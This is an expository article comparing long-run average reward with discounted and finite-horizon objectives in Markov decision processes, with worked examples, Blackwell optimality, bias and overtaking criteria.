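# Long-run averages as objectives for agents, compared with reward maximisation

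## How an unending stream of rewards or costs can be scored

An agent with a long-run average objective acts forever and aims to maximise its average reward per step, or minimise its average cost per step, over its whole future. No finite loss at the start, however large, affects this average, because the loss averages out to zero over infinitely many steps. The more familiar objectives in artificial intelligence and economics either give near rewards more weight than distant ones or stop counting at a fixed date.

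The mathematics of long-run averages grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and it suits tasks with no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling a data centre's temperature. The long-run average reward is sometimes called "gain", and Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, a report on a competition between programs that analyse probabilistic systems, list limit-average reward, steady-state reward and mean payoff as synonyms. They argue that the average captures performance over an unknown horizon much better than a discounted score does, though its algorithms are slower, and that researchers in formal verification have studied it far more than those in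 AI or robotics. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, also calls it under-studied.

The agent can average a cost or a prediction error instead of a reward. One such error is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model had assigned to what happened.

### A pump that wears out

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action.

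As a small example, suppose a pump is either good or worn at each step. When it is good, the operator can only run it, which earns 4, and with probability 1/4 the pump is worn by the next step. When it is worn, the operator can either run it, which earns 1 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 3 (a reward of −3) and makes it good by the next step.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the present state or the whole history. Once the operator has chosen a policy, chance alone determines the run, which is an endless sequence of states and actions with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. If the operator considers only the present state and never randomises, the only two policies are to repair the pump whenever it is worn or never to repair it.

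### Four scoring rules

Which of the two is better depends on how the rewards are added up. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) presents the usual formulas together, including the finite-horizon sum, which gives the greedy rule when the horizon is one step.

| Rule | Score of a run | Better action for a worn pump |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | r₀ | Run on |
| Finite-horizon sum | r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ | Run on if n is 1 or 2, repair if n is 3 or more |
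| Discounted sum | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1 | Run on if γ is below 2/3, repair if it is above |
| Long-run average | limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows | Repair |

A greedy operator compares 1 for running on with −3 for repairing, and never repairs. With two steps left, running on still earns more, 2 against 1. With three steps left, repairing now earns −3, then 4, then an expected 3.25 (the pump is still good with probability 3/4 and earns 4, and otherwise earns 1). That totals 4.25, against 3 for running on. The discounted sum also switches from favouring running on to favouring repair as γ rises. Over an endless run, always repairing earns 2.6 per step, as calculated below, and never repairing earns 1.

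The finite-horizon sum suits a task with an end date. For a task without one, somebody has to choose the horizon n, and the choice can lead to odd failures. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can collect a prize only once, and the prize is worth (k − 1)/k if collected at step k, so it grows with waiting. If the agent always looks two steps ahead, collecting at the next step always looks better than collecting now, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

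Geometric discounting, the kind in the table, avoids this change of mind, because a plan that maximised the discounted sum yesterday still maximises it today. But the discount factor sets an effective horizon. Half of the total weight falls on the first ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps, which is between 13 and 14 for γ = 0.95, and Hutter points out that for every such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Raising γ towards 1 lengthens this horizon. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 (a Blackwell-optimal policy) also maximises the long-run average, but how close γ must be depends on the MDP.

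The phrase "reward maximisation" does not specify which of the four rules is used. In reinforcement learning, the part of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent receives a reward at every step and normally aims to maximise a sum of rewards, usually a discounted one. Some reinforcement-learning methods maximise the long-run average instead. Naik and colleagues credit Schwartz with the first such algorithm, in 1993, and by 1996 there were enough of them for Mahadevan to write a survey, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, with experiments in a grid world and on a simulated robot. The contrast between "the long-run average" and "reward maximisation" is therefore about how to combine the same rewards. Whether the agent should measure reward, cost or prediction error at each step is a separate decision, and any of these can be used with any of the four rules.

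### When the running average never settles

The long-run average is defined as a limit, and that limit does not always exist. Hutter gives a run whose rewards are all 1 or 0, in blocks of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The running average is 1/3 after 3 steps, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 after 15, 21/31 after 31, and 1/3 after 63. Each new block is one step longer than all the earlier blocks combined, which is enough to keep the average from ever settling. Its troughs stay at 1/3 and its peaks approach 2/3.

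Mathematicians therefore work with two numbers that exist for every run with bounded rewards. The lower limit is the smallest value that the running average keeps coming arbitrarily close to, and the upper limit is the largest. For Hutter's blocks, they are 1/3 and 2/3. If the two are equal, the ordinary limit exists and has the same value.

Papers differ on whether to use the lower or the upper limit. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, maximise the lower limit for rewards and minimise the upper limit for costs, which is the cautious choice in both cases. Latha and colleagues also use the lower limit for rewards, but add that their results hold for the upper limit too. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, uses the upper limit.

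The choice between the two limits seldom matters in practice. *Computer aided synthesis* (2017) notes that both equal the average over the cycle when a run ends in a repeated cycle. For MDPs with finitely many states, Brázdil and colleagues observe that any policy with finite memory turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, on which the ordinary limit exists for almost every run. An agent deliberately producing Hutter's blocks would have to count ever longer stretches, which it can't do with finite memory.

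### The average as a matter of time shares

For policies that look only at the present state there is a short way to compute the average. Take the operator who always repairs, and let g and w be the shares of time that the pump spends good and worn. The pump is good at the next step if it was good and did not wear out, or if it was worn and the operator repaired it. Hence

g = ¾g + w, with g + w = 1,

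which gives g = 0.8 and w = 0.2. The average reward is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) = 2.6.

These shares form the stationary distribution of the policy: if the state follows this distribution now, it follows the same distribution one step later. Write d(s) for the share of time in state s and r(s) for the expected reward there under the policy. Then

long-run average = sum over all states s of d(s) × r(s).

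Naik and colleagues define average reward by this formula. A state with d(s) = 0 is transient, meaning that the run visits it only finitely many times, and its reward adds nothing to the sum. For the operator who never repairs, the good state is transient, so the early steps that earned 4 don't affect the average, which is exactly 1.

A policy can have more than one stationary distribution. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for there to be only one, that the MDP is unichain, meaning that under every deterministic policy the states that keep recurring form a single group, possibly with some transient states as well. The pump meets this condition. If a policy leaves two separate groups of recurring states, each group has its own time shares and its own average, and which group's values apply depends on the starting state or on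 chance.

Time shares also make sense when the probabilities never converge. Suppose a pump wears out after every step of use and its operator always repairs it. The pump would alternate between good and worn forever, so the probability that it is good at a given step would be 1 or 0, depending on whether the step is even or odd. Its long-run share of time in the good state would still be one half.

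### One number for the policy or one for each run

A policy in an uncertain world has many possible runs, each with its own average. Brázdil and colleagues illustrate this with a server for file downloads. A user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected average is 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 20 = 416 kB per second, a speed that no user gets. The administrator, who serves thousands of people, may reasonably care about this average. A single user would rather know the chance of a fast connection, such as one averaging at least 1,500 kB per second.

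An expectation objective is to make the expected average as high as possible, while a satisfaction objective is to make it as likely as possible that the run's average reaches a threshold. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines them in the example of an investor who wants the highest expected long-run profit, subject to a probability of at least 95% that the average is not negative. With a single reward, either objective alone needs only a fixed choice of action in each state, but combining them may require a policy that remembers the past and chooses at random.

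With the pump, the average of a run equals the expected average with probability 1. If the operator always repairs, that average is 2.6. Gaba distinguishes this almost-sure satisfaction from sure satisfaction, which must hold on every conceivable run, even if an adversary rather than chance decides when the pump wears out. An adversary would wear it out after each step of use, so the rewards under the repair policy would run 4, −3, 4, −3 and average 0.5. Never repairing guarantees an average of at least 1. An operator who wants a guarantee over every run should therefore leave the pump worn, while one who is content with probability 1 should repair it. The adversarial run has probability zero in the model, so the sure guarantee is useful mainly to somebody who does not trust the model's probabilities.

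Definitions also differ in when they take the expectation. Papers on reinforcement learning tend to take it first. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the average of a policy as the upper limit, as T grows, of the expected total reward over T steps divided by T. Brázdil and colleagues score each run first and then take the expectation over runs. The results can differ, for example if an agent tosses a fair coin once and then follows either Hutter's blocks or the same blocks with ones and zeros swapped. Its expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so its expected running average is always 1/2. But the running average has a lower limit of 1/3 on each of the two runs, so the expected lower limit is also 1/3. The two methods agree for policies with finite memory, because the running average then converges on almost every run.

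### What a finite opening stretch can change

An objective is prefix-independent if its value stays the same when one alters any finite opening stretch of the run. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) puts the condition in terms of the tail: two runs that end in the same infinite sequence must get the same score. The long-run average meets it, and the proof takes two lines. Put k steps with a total reward of P in front of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Then

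(P + r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/(k + n) = P/(k + n) + [n/(k + n)] × (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n.

As n grows, P/(k + n) goes to 0 and n/(k + n) goes to 1, so the run has the same long-run average with or without the new beginning.

The argument holds for both the lower and the upper limit, whatever the size of P. A loss of 1,000 at the start lowers the average over the first thousand steps by 1 and the average over the first million by 0.001, and it has no effect on the limit.

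None of the other three rules has this property. The greedy score counts only the first step, and a finite sum includes all of P if its horizon is long enough. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) calls the discounted sum prefix-linear, meaning that the score of the whole run equals the discounted sum of the first k rewards plus γ to the power k times the score of the rest. With γ = 0.9 and an opening of 20 steps, all later steps together carry about 12% of the weight.

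Requirements that involve no numbers can also be prefix-independent or not. Gaba notes that "visit A again and again" is prefix-independent, while "never visit B" is not, because a single early visit to B violates it permanently. The long-run average does not reflect one-off gains and losses, so a separate quantity, the bias, measures them.

### Where a run can stay

The proof above assumes that changing the beginning of a run leaves the rest unchanged. In an MDP, however, an early action can affect the long-run average by changing which states can be reached later. Two notions describe when this can happen.

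An MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. No mistake is permanent in such an MDP, and the best achievable average is the same from every starting state. The pump MDP is communicating because use wears the pump out and a repair makes it good again. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) also describes weakly communicating MDPs, which meet a slightly weaker condition with the same consequence. They may contain extra states that are left for good under every policy, such as a factory-new state that the pump occupies only before its first use.

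Most larger MDPs contain regions, and a region in which an agent can stay is called an "end component". In a building where some doors open only one way, for example, a group of rooms and a list of permitted doors form an end component if they meet two conditions. No door on the list ever leads out of the group, and the listed doors let you walk from any room in the group to any other. Even a small chance of leaving breaks the first condition. A door that opens onto the next room 99 times in 100 and onto the street once cannot be on the list, because somebody who keeps using it will eventually end up in the street.

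Suppose the pump has a third state, wrecked, in which it earns 0 forever, and the operator of a good pump has a second action, overdrive. Overdrive earns 6 instead of 4, but wrecks the pump with probability 1/100. The MDP is then no longer communicating. The good and worn states, together with ordinary running, running on and repair, form an end component, and so does the wrecked state by itself. The worn state with only the running-on action is a smaller end component inside the larger one, so theorists often refer to maximal end components, which are not contained in any larger one. Overdrive does not belong to any end component.

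Chatterjee and colleagues use the fact that, under any policy, almost every run eventually enters a maximal end component and never leaves it, and the agent takes actions outside these components only finitely often. By prefix independence, the rewards from those actions do not affect the long-run average. For example, an operator who repairs every worn pump and overdrives every good one earns 6 instead of 4 in each good step until the pump breaks, but has a long-run average of 0 with probability 1.

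## The two-choice problem: when discounted and average reward choose differently

An even smaller example shows why the pump's operator changed policy as the discount factor rose. Naik and colleagues describe an endless task, the two-choice MDP, in which the agent can go left or right in state 0 and has only one action in every other state. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Both routes lead back to state 0.

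Suppose each route takes five steps and the 2 arrives on the fifth. An agent that always goes left earns 1 every five steps, a long-run average of 0.2, while one that always goes right averages 0.4. This ranking depends on the length of the loops. If the left loop took only two steps, going left would average 0.5 and would be the better choice.

With discounting, the values from state 0 are

left: 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

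right: 2γ⁴ + 2γ⁹ + 2γ¹⁴ + … = 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵).

The denominators are equal, so going right is better exactly when 2γ⁴ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.841. An agent with γ = 0.8 therefore goes left forever and earns half the reward it could. If the reward of 2 arrived one step later and the loops were still equally long, the threshold would be about 0.871.

### Blackwell optimality

Going right is the best policy for every γ between 0.841 and 1, which makes it Blackwell-optimal. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) defines the Blackwell threshold as the smallest number such that, for any discount factor above it, every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. This threshold is the MDP's critical discount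 factor.

To prove that a threshold below 1 exists, it is enough to consider policies that fix one action for each state, and a finite MDP has only finitely many of these. Each policy's discounted values solve a system of linear equations, one per state, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio. Unless it is zero for every γ, its numerator has finitely many roots, so the policies' order in that state can change only finitely often as γ rises from 0 to 1. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last change, and above it the ranking is fixed. In the two-choice MDP, the difference in state 0 is (1 − 2γ⁴)/(1 − γ⁵), which has one root between 0 and 1.

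*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes this result as a division of the discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. It also extends Blackwell's idea to risk-sensitive agents.

The argument fails when there are infinitely many states. Hutter's example of a one-off prize that grows with waiting needs a new state for every step. The best time to collect the prize is step 4 when γ = 0.9 and step 32 when γ = 0.999, and it gets later without limit as γ approaches 1. No single policy therefore stays optimal, and the limit of these policies is to wait forever and earn nothing.

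### Why a designer cannot know the threshold

If both loops of the two-choice MDP are lengthened to 100 steps, with the reward of 2 on the last step, the threshold rises to about 0.993, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 always goes left. If the loops stay at five steps but the delayed reward drops from 2 to 1.01, the threshold is about 0.9975, and it approaches 1 as the delayed reward approaches 1. So no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every MDP, even among those with the same few states.

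A general bound requires assumptions about the rewards and transition probabilities. Allamigeon and colleagues assume that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. Even then, the threshold can be extremely high. One of their constructions, restated here using rewards and small example numbers, is a lottery with five states. In the starting state, the agent can refuse to play and earn 0, or pay 3 for a ticket. To win, it must succeed in four draws in a row, each with a 1/10 chance of success, and any failure sends it back to the start. If it wins, it earns 1 per step forever.

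An agent that keeps buying tickets eventually wins with probability 1, so its long-run average reward is 1, compared with 0 if it refuses. A discounted agent buys only if γ is above about 0.99997. If the chance in each draw were 1/100 instead, γ would have to be above about 0.999999997. Neither a designer who did not know the odds nor an agent that had never won could tell these cases apart.

Someone who does know W, M and the number of states can use a proven bound, which is fairly mild for problems without chance. Allamigeon and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in a deterministic problem with n states, discounting yields the best long-run average once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8Wn³. The two-choice MDP has nine states and W = 2, so any γ above 0.99992 is guaranteed to work, although 0.85 is enough. In problems with chance, the Blackwell threshold can be so close to 1 that 1/(1 − γ) is of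 the order of 2 to the power n/3, which doubles with every three extra states. The threshold also depends on the rewards, so *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) defines a separate one for each list of rewards.

Choosing a very high γ to be safe raises the known bounds on computing time, which grow with 1/(1 − γ). For some methods that must learn the model's parameters from experience, the bounds grow with the cube of that quantity, so going from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies them by a million. Naik and colleagues also say that most algorithms for learning discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1. They therefore recommend learning the average directly, as Differential Q-learning does. Their objection is strongest when the agent has to learn how its world works. A planner with a complete model needs only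 enough computing time to handle the threshold, though that time may be very long.

### Discounted values averaged over the run

There is an exact link between the two objectives that holds for every discount factor. Take a fixed policy with a single stationary distribution. Let v(s) be its discounted value from state s, r(s) its expected reward there, d(s) its long-run share of time in s, and P(s, s′) the probability that it moves from s to s′. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

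v(s) = r(s) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s, s′) v(s′).

Multiply both sides by d(s) and add over all states. The left side becomes J, the discounted value averaged over the time that the agent spends in each state. The reward term becomes the long-run average. In the last term, each v(s′) gets the weight "sum over s of d(s) P(s, s′)", which equals d(s′) because the distribution is stationary, so the term comes to γJ. Hence

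J = long-run average + γJ, or long-run average = (1 − γ)J.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) derive this identity line by line in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, which studies when battery-powered sensors should send updates. As the two-choice MDP has already shown, the usual kind of discounted agent can fail to maximise the average, even though the identity seems to imply that maximising discounted value does so whatever the discount factor. The table compares the value from state 0 with J, the value averaged over each policy's own loop.

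| γ | From state 0: left | From state 0: right | Averaged over the loop: left | Averaged over the loop: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 | 20 | 40 |

Right is always twice as good as left by the averaged value, but left is better in the first two rows by the value from state 0. A standard algorithm such as Q-learning estimates the discounted value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It uses the value from state 0 because it makes the choice there, four steps away from the reward of 2. The state just before that reward has a high value and makes up a fifth of the right-hand loop, but the choice at state 0 doesn't take this into account.

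More generally, the weights d(s) depend on the policy. An agent that picks the best action in each state considers only the discounted values, but the average also depends on how its choices change the time it spends in each state. Naik and colleagues accept that an algorithm could estimate discounted values and maximise J itself. It would then maximise the average, and γ would affect only how well the algorithm learned. With the usual algorithms, γ also changes which policy counts as best. Xu and colleagues report that engineers who want a good average still often use discounted algorithms and carefully tune γ to improve the results.

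### When policies cannot be ranked

Naik and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of their paper, that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimisation problem. An optimisation problem needs a single number for each candidate. The usual discounted formulation gives each policy one number per state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy beats it in any state. This orders policies only partially, since one policy may be better than another from some states and worse from others.

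In a small MDP, the partial order is not a problem. Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus showed in 1959 that if the agent can use any policy, some policy is best in every state. Larger problems have too many states for a table with an entry for each state, so the agent uses a compact formula, such as a neural network, that can represent only some policies. These usually do not include the policy that is best in every state, and there may be no policy among them that is at least as good as the others in every state.

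A machine alternates between day and night shifts, and its controller cannot tell which shift it is. The fast setting earns 3 by day and nothing by night, and the slow setting earns nothing by day and 2 by night. The best policy is fast by day and slow by night, but this controller cannot carry it out. With γ = 0.5, the values of the two settings are as follows.

| Setting | Value from a day shift | Value from a night shift | Long-run average |
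|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always slow | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Neither setting has the higher discounted value in both columns. Choosing at random between them does not change this, because raising the chance of "fast" always raises the value by day and lowers it by night. The long-run average gives each setting a single number, which is higher for fast than for slow.

The trouble in this example disappears for γ above 2/3, when the fast setting is better from both shifts. More generally, suppose two policies have different averages, and each policy's average is the same from every starting state. Then the policy with the higher average is better from every starting state once γ is close enough to 1, because the difference in averages outweighs everything else. Policies with equal averages still need some further comparison. How close γ must be to 1 again depends on the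 MDP, and now also on which policies the agent can represent. If it can represent infinitely many, the counting proof that a threshold exists no longer applies.

Naik and colleagues also slightly overstate the case for average reward when they write that a total order guarantees an optimal representable policy. This is true of a finite set of policies, but in an infinite set every policy may have a slightly better one, just as there is no largest number below 1. An infinite set needs some further condition to guarantee an optimal policy.

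### Fixing where the agent starts

We can rank policies by their expected discounted value from a chosen starting state, or from a chosen probability distribution over starting states. This gives each policy a single value, so the optimisation problem is well defined, even for an agent that can represent only a few policies.

Naik and colleagues reject the reply for tasks that never end. They argue that it gives the beginning of the agent's life too much importance, and that the agent may never see its starting states again. In the example of the machine with two shifts, with γ = 0.5, a controller that starts on a night shift should choose the slow setting, and one that starts on a day shift should choose the fast one. After a thousand shifts, it no longer matters when the machine was first switched on, but the controller that started at night is still earning 1 per shift instead of 1.5.

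Two ways of repairing the objective both give the long-run average. One is to weight the states by how often the agent visits them, which gives the average by the identity above. The other is to let γ approach 1 for each policy before comparing policies. One could instead keep γ fixed and choose other weights, but somebody must then supply those weights from outside, and the agent is in effect working on a different problem with a different starting distribution.

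The reply is much stronger when tasks do restart. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) trains language models that write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Each question is a new task, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Discounting by the length of the reasoning makes an early correct answer worth more than a late one. For a finite set of policies and a fixed distribution of questions, the paper proves that a Blackwell threshold below 1 exists, even if the set leaves out most possible policies. At discount factors above the threshold, the best policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest average reasoning when it answers correctly.

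Below the threshold, the model may trade accuracy for speed. In a simplified version of their example, one policy always succeeds, taking three steps with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2. Another takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. The second policy has the higher discounted return when γ is below about 0.83. In experiments on mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting shortened answers substantially without reducing accuracy compared with undiscounted training. This supports discounting from a starting distribution for tasks that end, but does not answer the objection about endless tasks.

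### Discounting as a random restart

Adding random resets to the MDP can also turn a discounted problem into an average-reward problem. After every step, the agent returns to its starting state with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues as before. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to show that a result about the difficulty of planning with discounted reward also holds for average reward.

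The restarts cut the run into independent stretches with an average length of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The agent collects the reward that lies t steps after a restart only if the coin has let it continue t times in a row, which has probability γ to the power t. The expected reward in one stretch is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with the expected reward at each step in place of the r's, and this is the discounted value from the start. Dividing by the average length of a stretch gives

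long-run average with restarts = (1 − γ) × discounted value from the start.

In the two-choice MDP with γ = 0.8 and restarts into state 0, an agent that goes right reaches the fifth step with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The reward of 2 therefore has an expected value of about 0.82 when the agent chooses, less than the certain 1 on the left. Over the long run, going left averages about 0.30 per step and going right about 0.24. Left is the better policy in this MDP because restarts often cut the right-hand loop short and bring the agent back early from the left-hand one.

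In practice, a discount factor belongs in the objective if it describes a real feature of the problem. For example, γ = 0.95 does so if a machine has a 5% chance of breaking down after each step and a new one then starts from the same state. Without such breakdowns, an agent with γ = 0.95 still acts as if each step carried a 5% chance of one.

### When the two limits agree

Hutter instead compares average and discounted value by keeping the discounting fixed and evaluating from later and later times. For any sequence of bounded rewards, he considers the average of the first m rewards as m grows, and the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards as k grows. He divides the discounted value by the sum of its weights, so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. His main theorem is that if both quantities converge, their limits are equal. The theorem does not require the rewards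 to come from an MDP or the discounting to be geometric, but the weights must have a finite sum and never increase with time.

Requiring both limits to exist is a serious restriction. An agent that always goes right in the two-choice MDP has a long-run average of 0.4, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted value cycles forever between about 0.32, just after a prize, and 0.49, just before one, so it has no limit. Geometric discounting covers about the same number of future steps at every age, so the cycle never averages out.

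If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step k has an effective horizon of k further steps, so it looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter proves that when the horizon grows in proportion to age, as it does here, the average reward has a limit exactly when the discounted value has one. If the horizon grows faster, the discounted value can converge even when the average does not. For example, weights of 1/(k ln² k) give a horizon of about k², and the discounted value then converges to 1/2 for Hutter's reward sequence, in which alternating blocks of ones and zeros double in length.

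The theorem compares two scores for one stream of rewards, so it does not imply that an agent maximising one score will also maximise the other.

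## A large loss paid once: what the average ignores and how to limit it

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. Policy A earns 1 at every step. Policy B loses 1,000 at the first step and earns 1 at every later step. Policy C loses 1,000,000 at the first step and earns 1.01 at every later step.

Their long-run averages are 1, 1 and 1.01, so an agent that maximises the average chooses C. If only A and B are available, it has no reason to choose A over B. After n steps, A has earned n in total and C has earned 1.01(n − 1) − 1,000,000, so C's total passes A's only after about 100 million steps. This takes just over three years if a step lasts a second, and about 274,000 years if it lasts a day. An agent that maximises a discounted sum chooses C only if γ is above about 0.99999999.

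A designer who adopts the long-run average because it tolerates short-run losses must also accept that a one-off loss that brings no benefit, like B's, does not count against a policy, and that the agent will take a one-off loss of any size in exchange for even a tiny permanent improvement. If C earned 1.000001 per step instead of 1.01, it would need a trillion steps to catch up with A, and the agent would still choose C. Recurring losses can also leave the average unchanged. An agent that earns 1 per step, except at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it loses 1,000, still averages 1, though it falls further and further behind A.

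*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives a more practical case, in which a decision-maker, such as a lender, learns how an applicant turns out only by accepting them. If the lender discounts future rewards, the best policy is to stop lending after a bad enough record. Under the long-run average, every optimal policy keeps accepting applicants with positive probability, whatever the record so far, because the eventual reward outweighs any short-term loss from learning. The average is the same for a lender who accepts everybody while learning and one who accepts each applicant with a small fixed probability, even though the second learns far more slowly.

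*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that an agent can also put off acting well for any number of steps without lowering its average, if its early actions do no permanent damage.

### Bias and the average-reward optimality equation

The bias of a policy measures these one-off gains and losses. If g is the policy's long-run average, its bias from state s is

h(s) = expected value of (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …

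For policy A, every term is 0, so the bias is 0. For policy B, the first term is −1,000 − 1 = −1,001 and all the others are 0, so the bias is −1,001. The difference, 1,001, is A's permanent lead over B in total reward. If the rewards follow a repeating cycle, the sum may never settle, in which case the bias is the long-run average of the partial sums.

An identity in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) connects bias with ordinary totals. When g is the same from every state,

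expected total over T steps = T × g + h(s) − expected bias of the state reached after T steps.

In a finite MDP, the two bias terms stay bounded while T × g keeps growing, so the average eventually outweighs them.

Bias also appears in the equation that an agent can solve to find the best average. If that average is the same from every starting state, the average-reward optimality equation is

g + h(s) = maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

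Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, so the sum is the expected bias of the next state. On the left, h(s) is the bias of the current state, and g is the average reward per step. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state achieves the best long-run average.

For the pump in the first section, the solution is g = 2.6, with a bias of 1.12 when the pump is good and −4.48 when it is worn. In the worn state, repairing gives −3 + 1.12 = −1.88, and running on gives 1 − 4.48 = −3.48. Repairing is better because it earns 4 less at this step but leaves the pump in a state worth 5.6 more. The left side of the equation is also 2.6 − 4.48 = −1.88.

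When the best average depends on the state, a second equation has to come first. As *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* sets out, the agent first solves

g(s) = maximum over actions a of [sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)]

and keeps only the actions that reach this maximum. It then solves the earlier equation, with g(s) in place of g, using those actions alone. In the choice between A, B and C, the first step leads to a future that averages 1, 1 or 1.01, so the agent discards A and B at once. Rewards appear only in the other equation, where C is the only option left, so the agent never weighs the loss of 1,000,000 against anything.

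### Bias optimality and the prize that can wait

A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest possible average and, among the policies with that average, the highest bias from every state. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that such a policy exists in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. Bias optimality ranks A above B, but it still ranks C above A, because it compares averages before biases.

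Solving the optimality equation is not always enough to find a bias-optimal policy. In an example from *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, an agent in state x can stay there and earn 0, or move to state z, earning 1 for the move and 0 ever after. Both choices average 0, but moving has a bias of 1 and staying has a bias of 0. With h(x) = 1 and h(z) = 0, moving gives 1 + 0 and staying gives 0 + 1, so both satisfy the equation. The 1 for staying represents the reward for a later move to z, which an agent that always stays never collects.

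A further equation breaks this tie. It amounts to maximising the long-run average again, with −h as the reward at each step and only the actions not yet ruled out. Staying in x then averages −1 and moving to z averages 0, so the agent moves and collects the prize.

### Overtaking and Blackwell optimality as tie-breakers

Economists who compare endless streams of consumption often use the overtaking criterion instead. One stream is at least as good as another if its running total eventually stays level with or ahead of the other's, apart from shortfalls that shrink to zero. The criterion therefore ranks C first, then A, then B.

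This criterion leaves some simple pairs unranked. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) adapts an example with two reward streams, (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …). The first stream's lead in total reward alternates forever between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, neither stream stays ahead, so no policy is optimal. The long-run average does rank the streams, but it ranks them as equal even if c is a million, because both average 1.

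The average overtaking criterion compares the average lead instead, which here is 1 − c, so the first stream is better if c is below 1 and the second is better if c is above 1. In finite MDPs, this criterion is equivalent to bias optimality. Jonsson also gives a reason to regard it as more than a convenient tie-breaker. He lists five conditions that a ranking might satisfy. For example, raising the reward at any single step makes a stream better, and swapping the rewards of two steps doesn't affect its ranking. The long-run average violates the first of these two. He proves that if a ranking satisfies all five conditions, any policy optimal under it is also optimal under average overtaking. The result covers policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

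Streams can still tie on average overtaking, as Jonsson's two do when c = 1. Blackwell optimality breaks this tie, for a reason that can be seen in an expansion in IISc's *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science:

discounted value = g/(1 − γ) + h + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

For γ close enough to 1, the policy with the higher average ranks first. Higher bias breaks ties in the average, and the remainder breaks ties in the bias. When c = 1, the first stream is ahead by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below 1. Blackwell optimality therefore ranks a reward now above the same reward later, which violates Jonsson's condition about swapping. Two Blackwell-optimal policies must have the same expected reward at every step, so they can differ only in risk.

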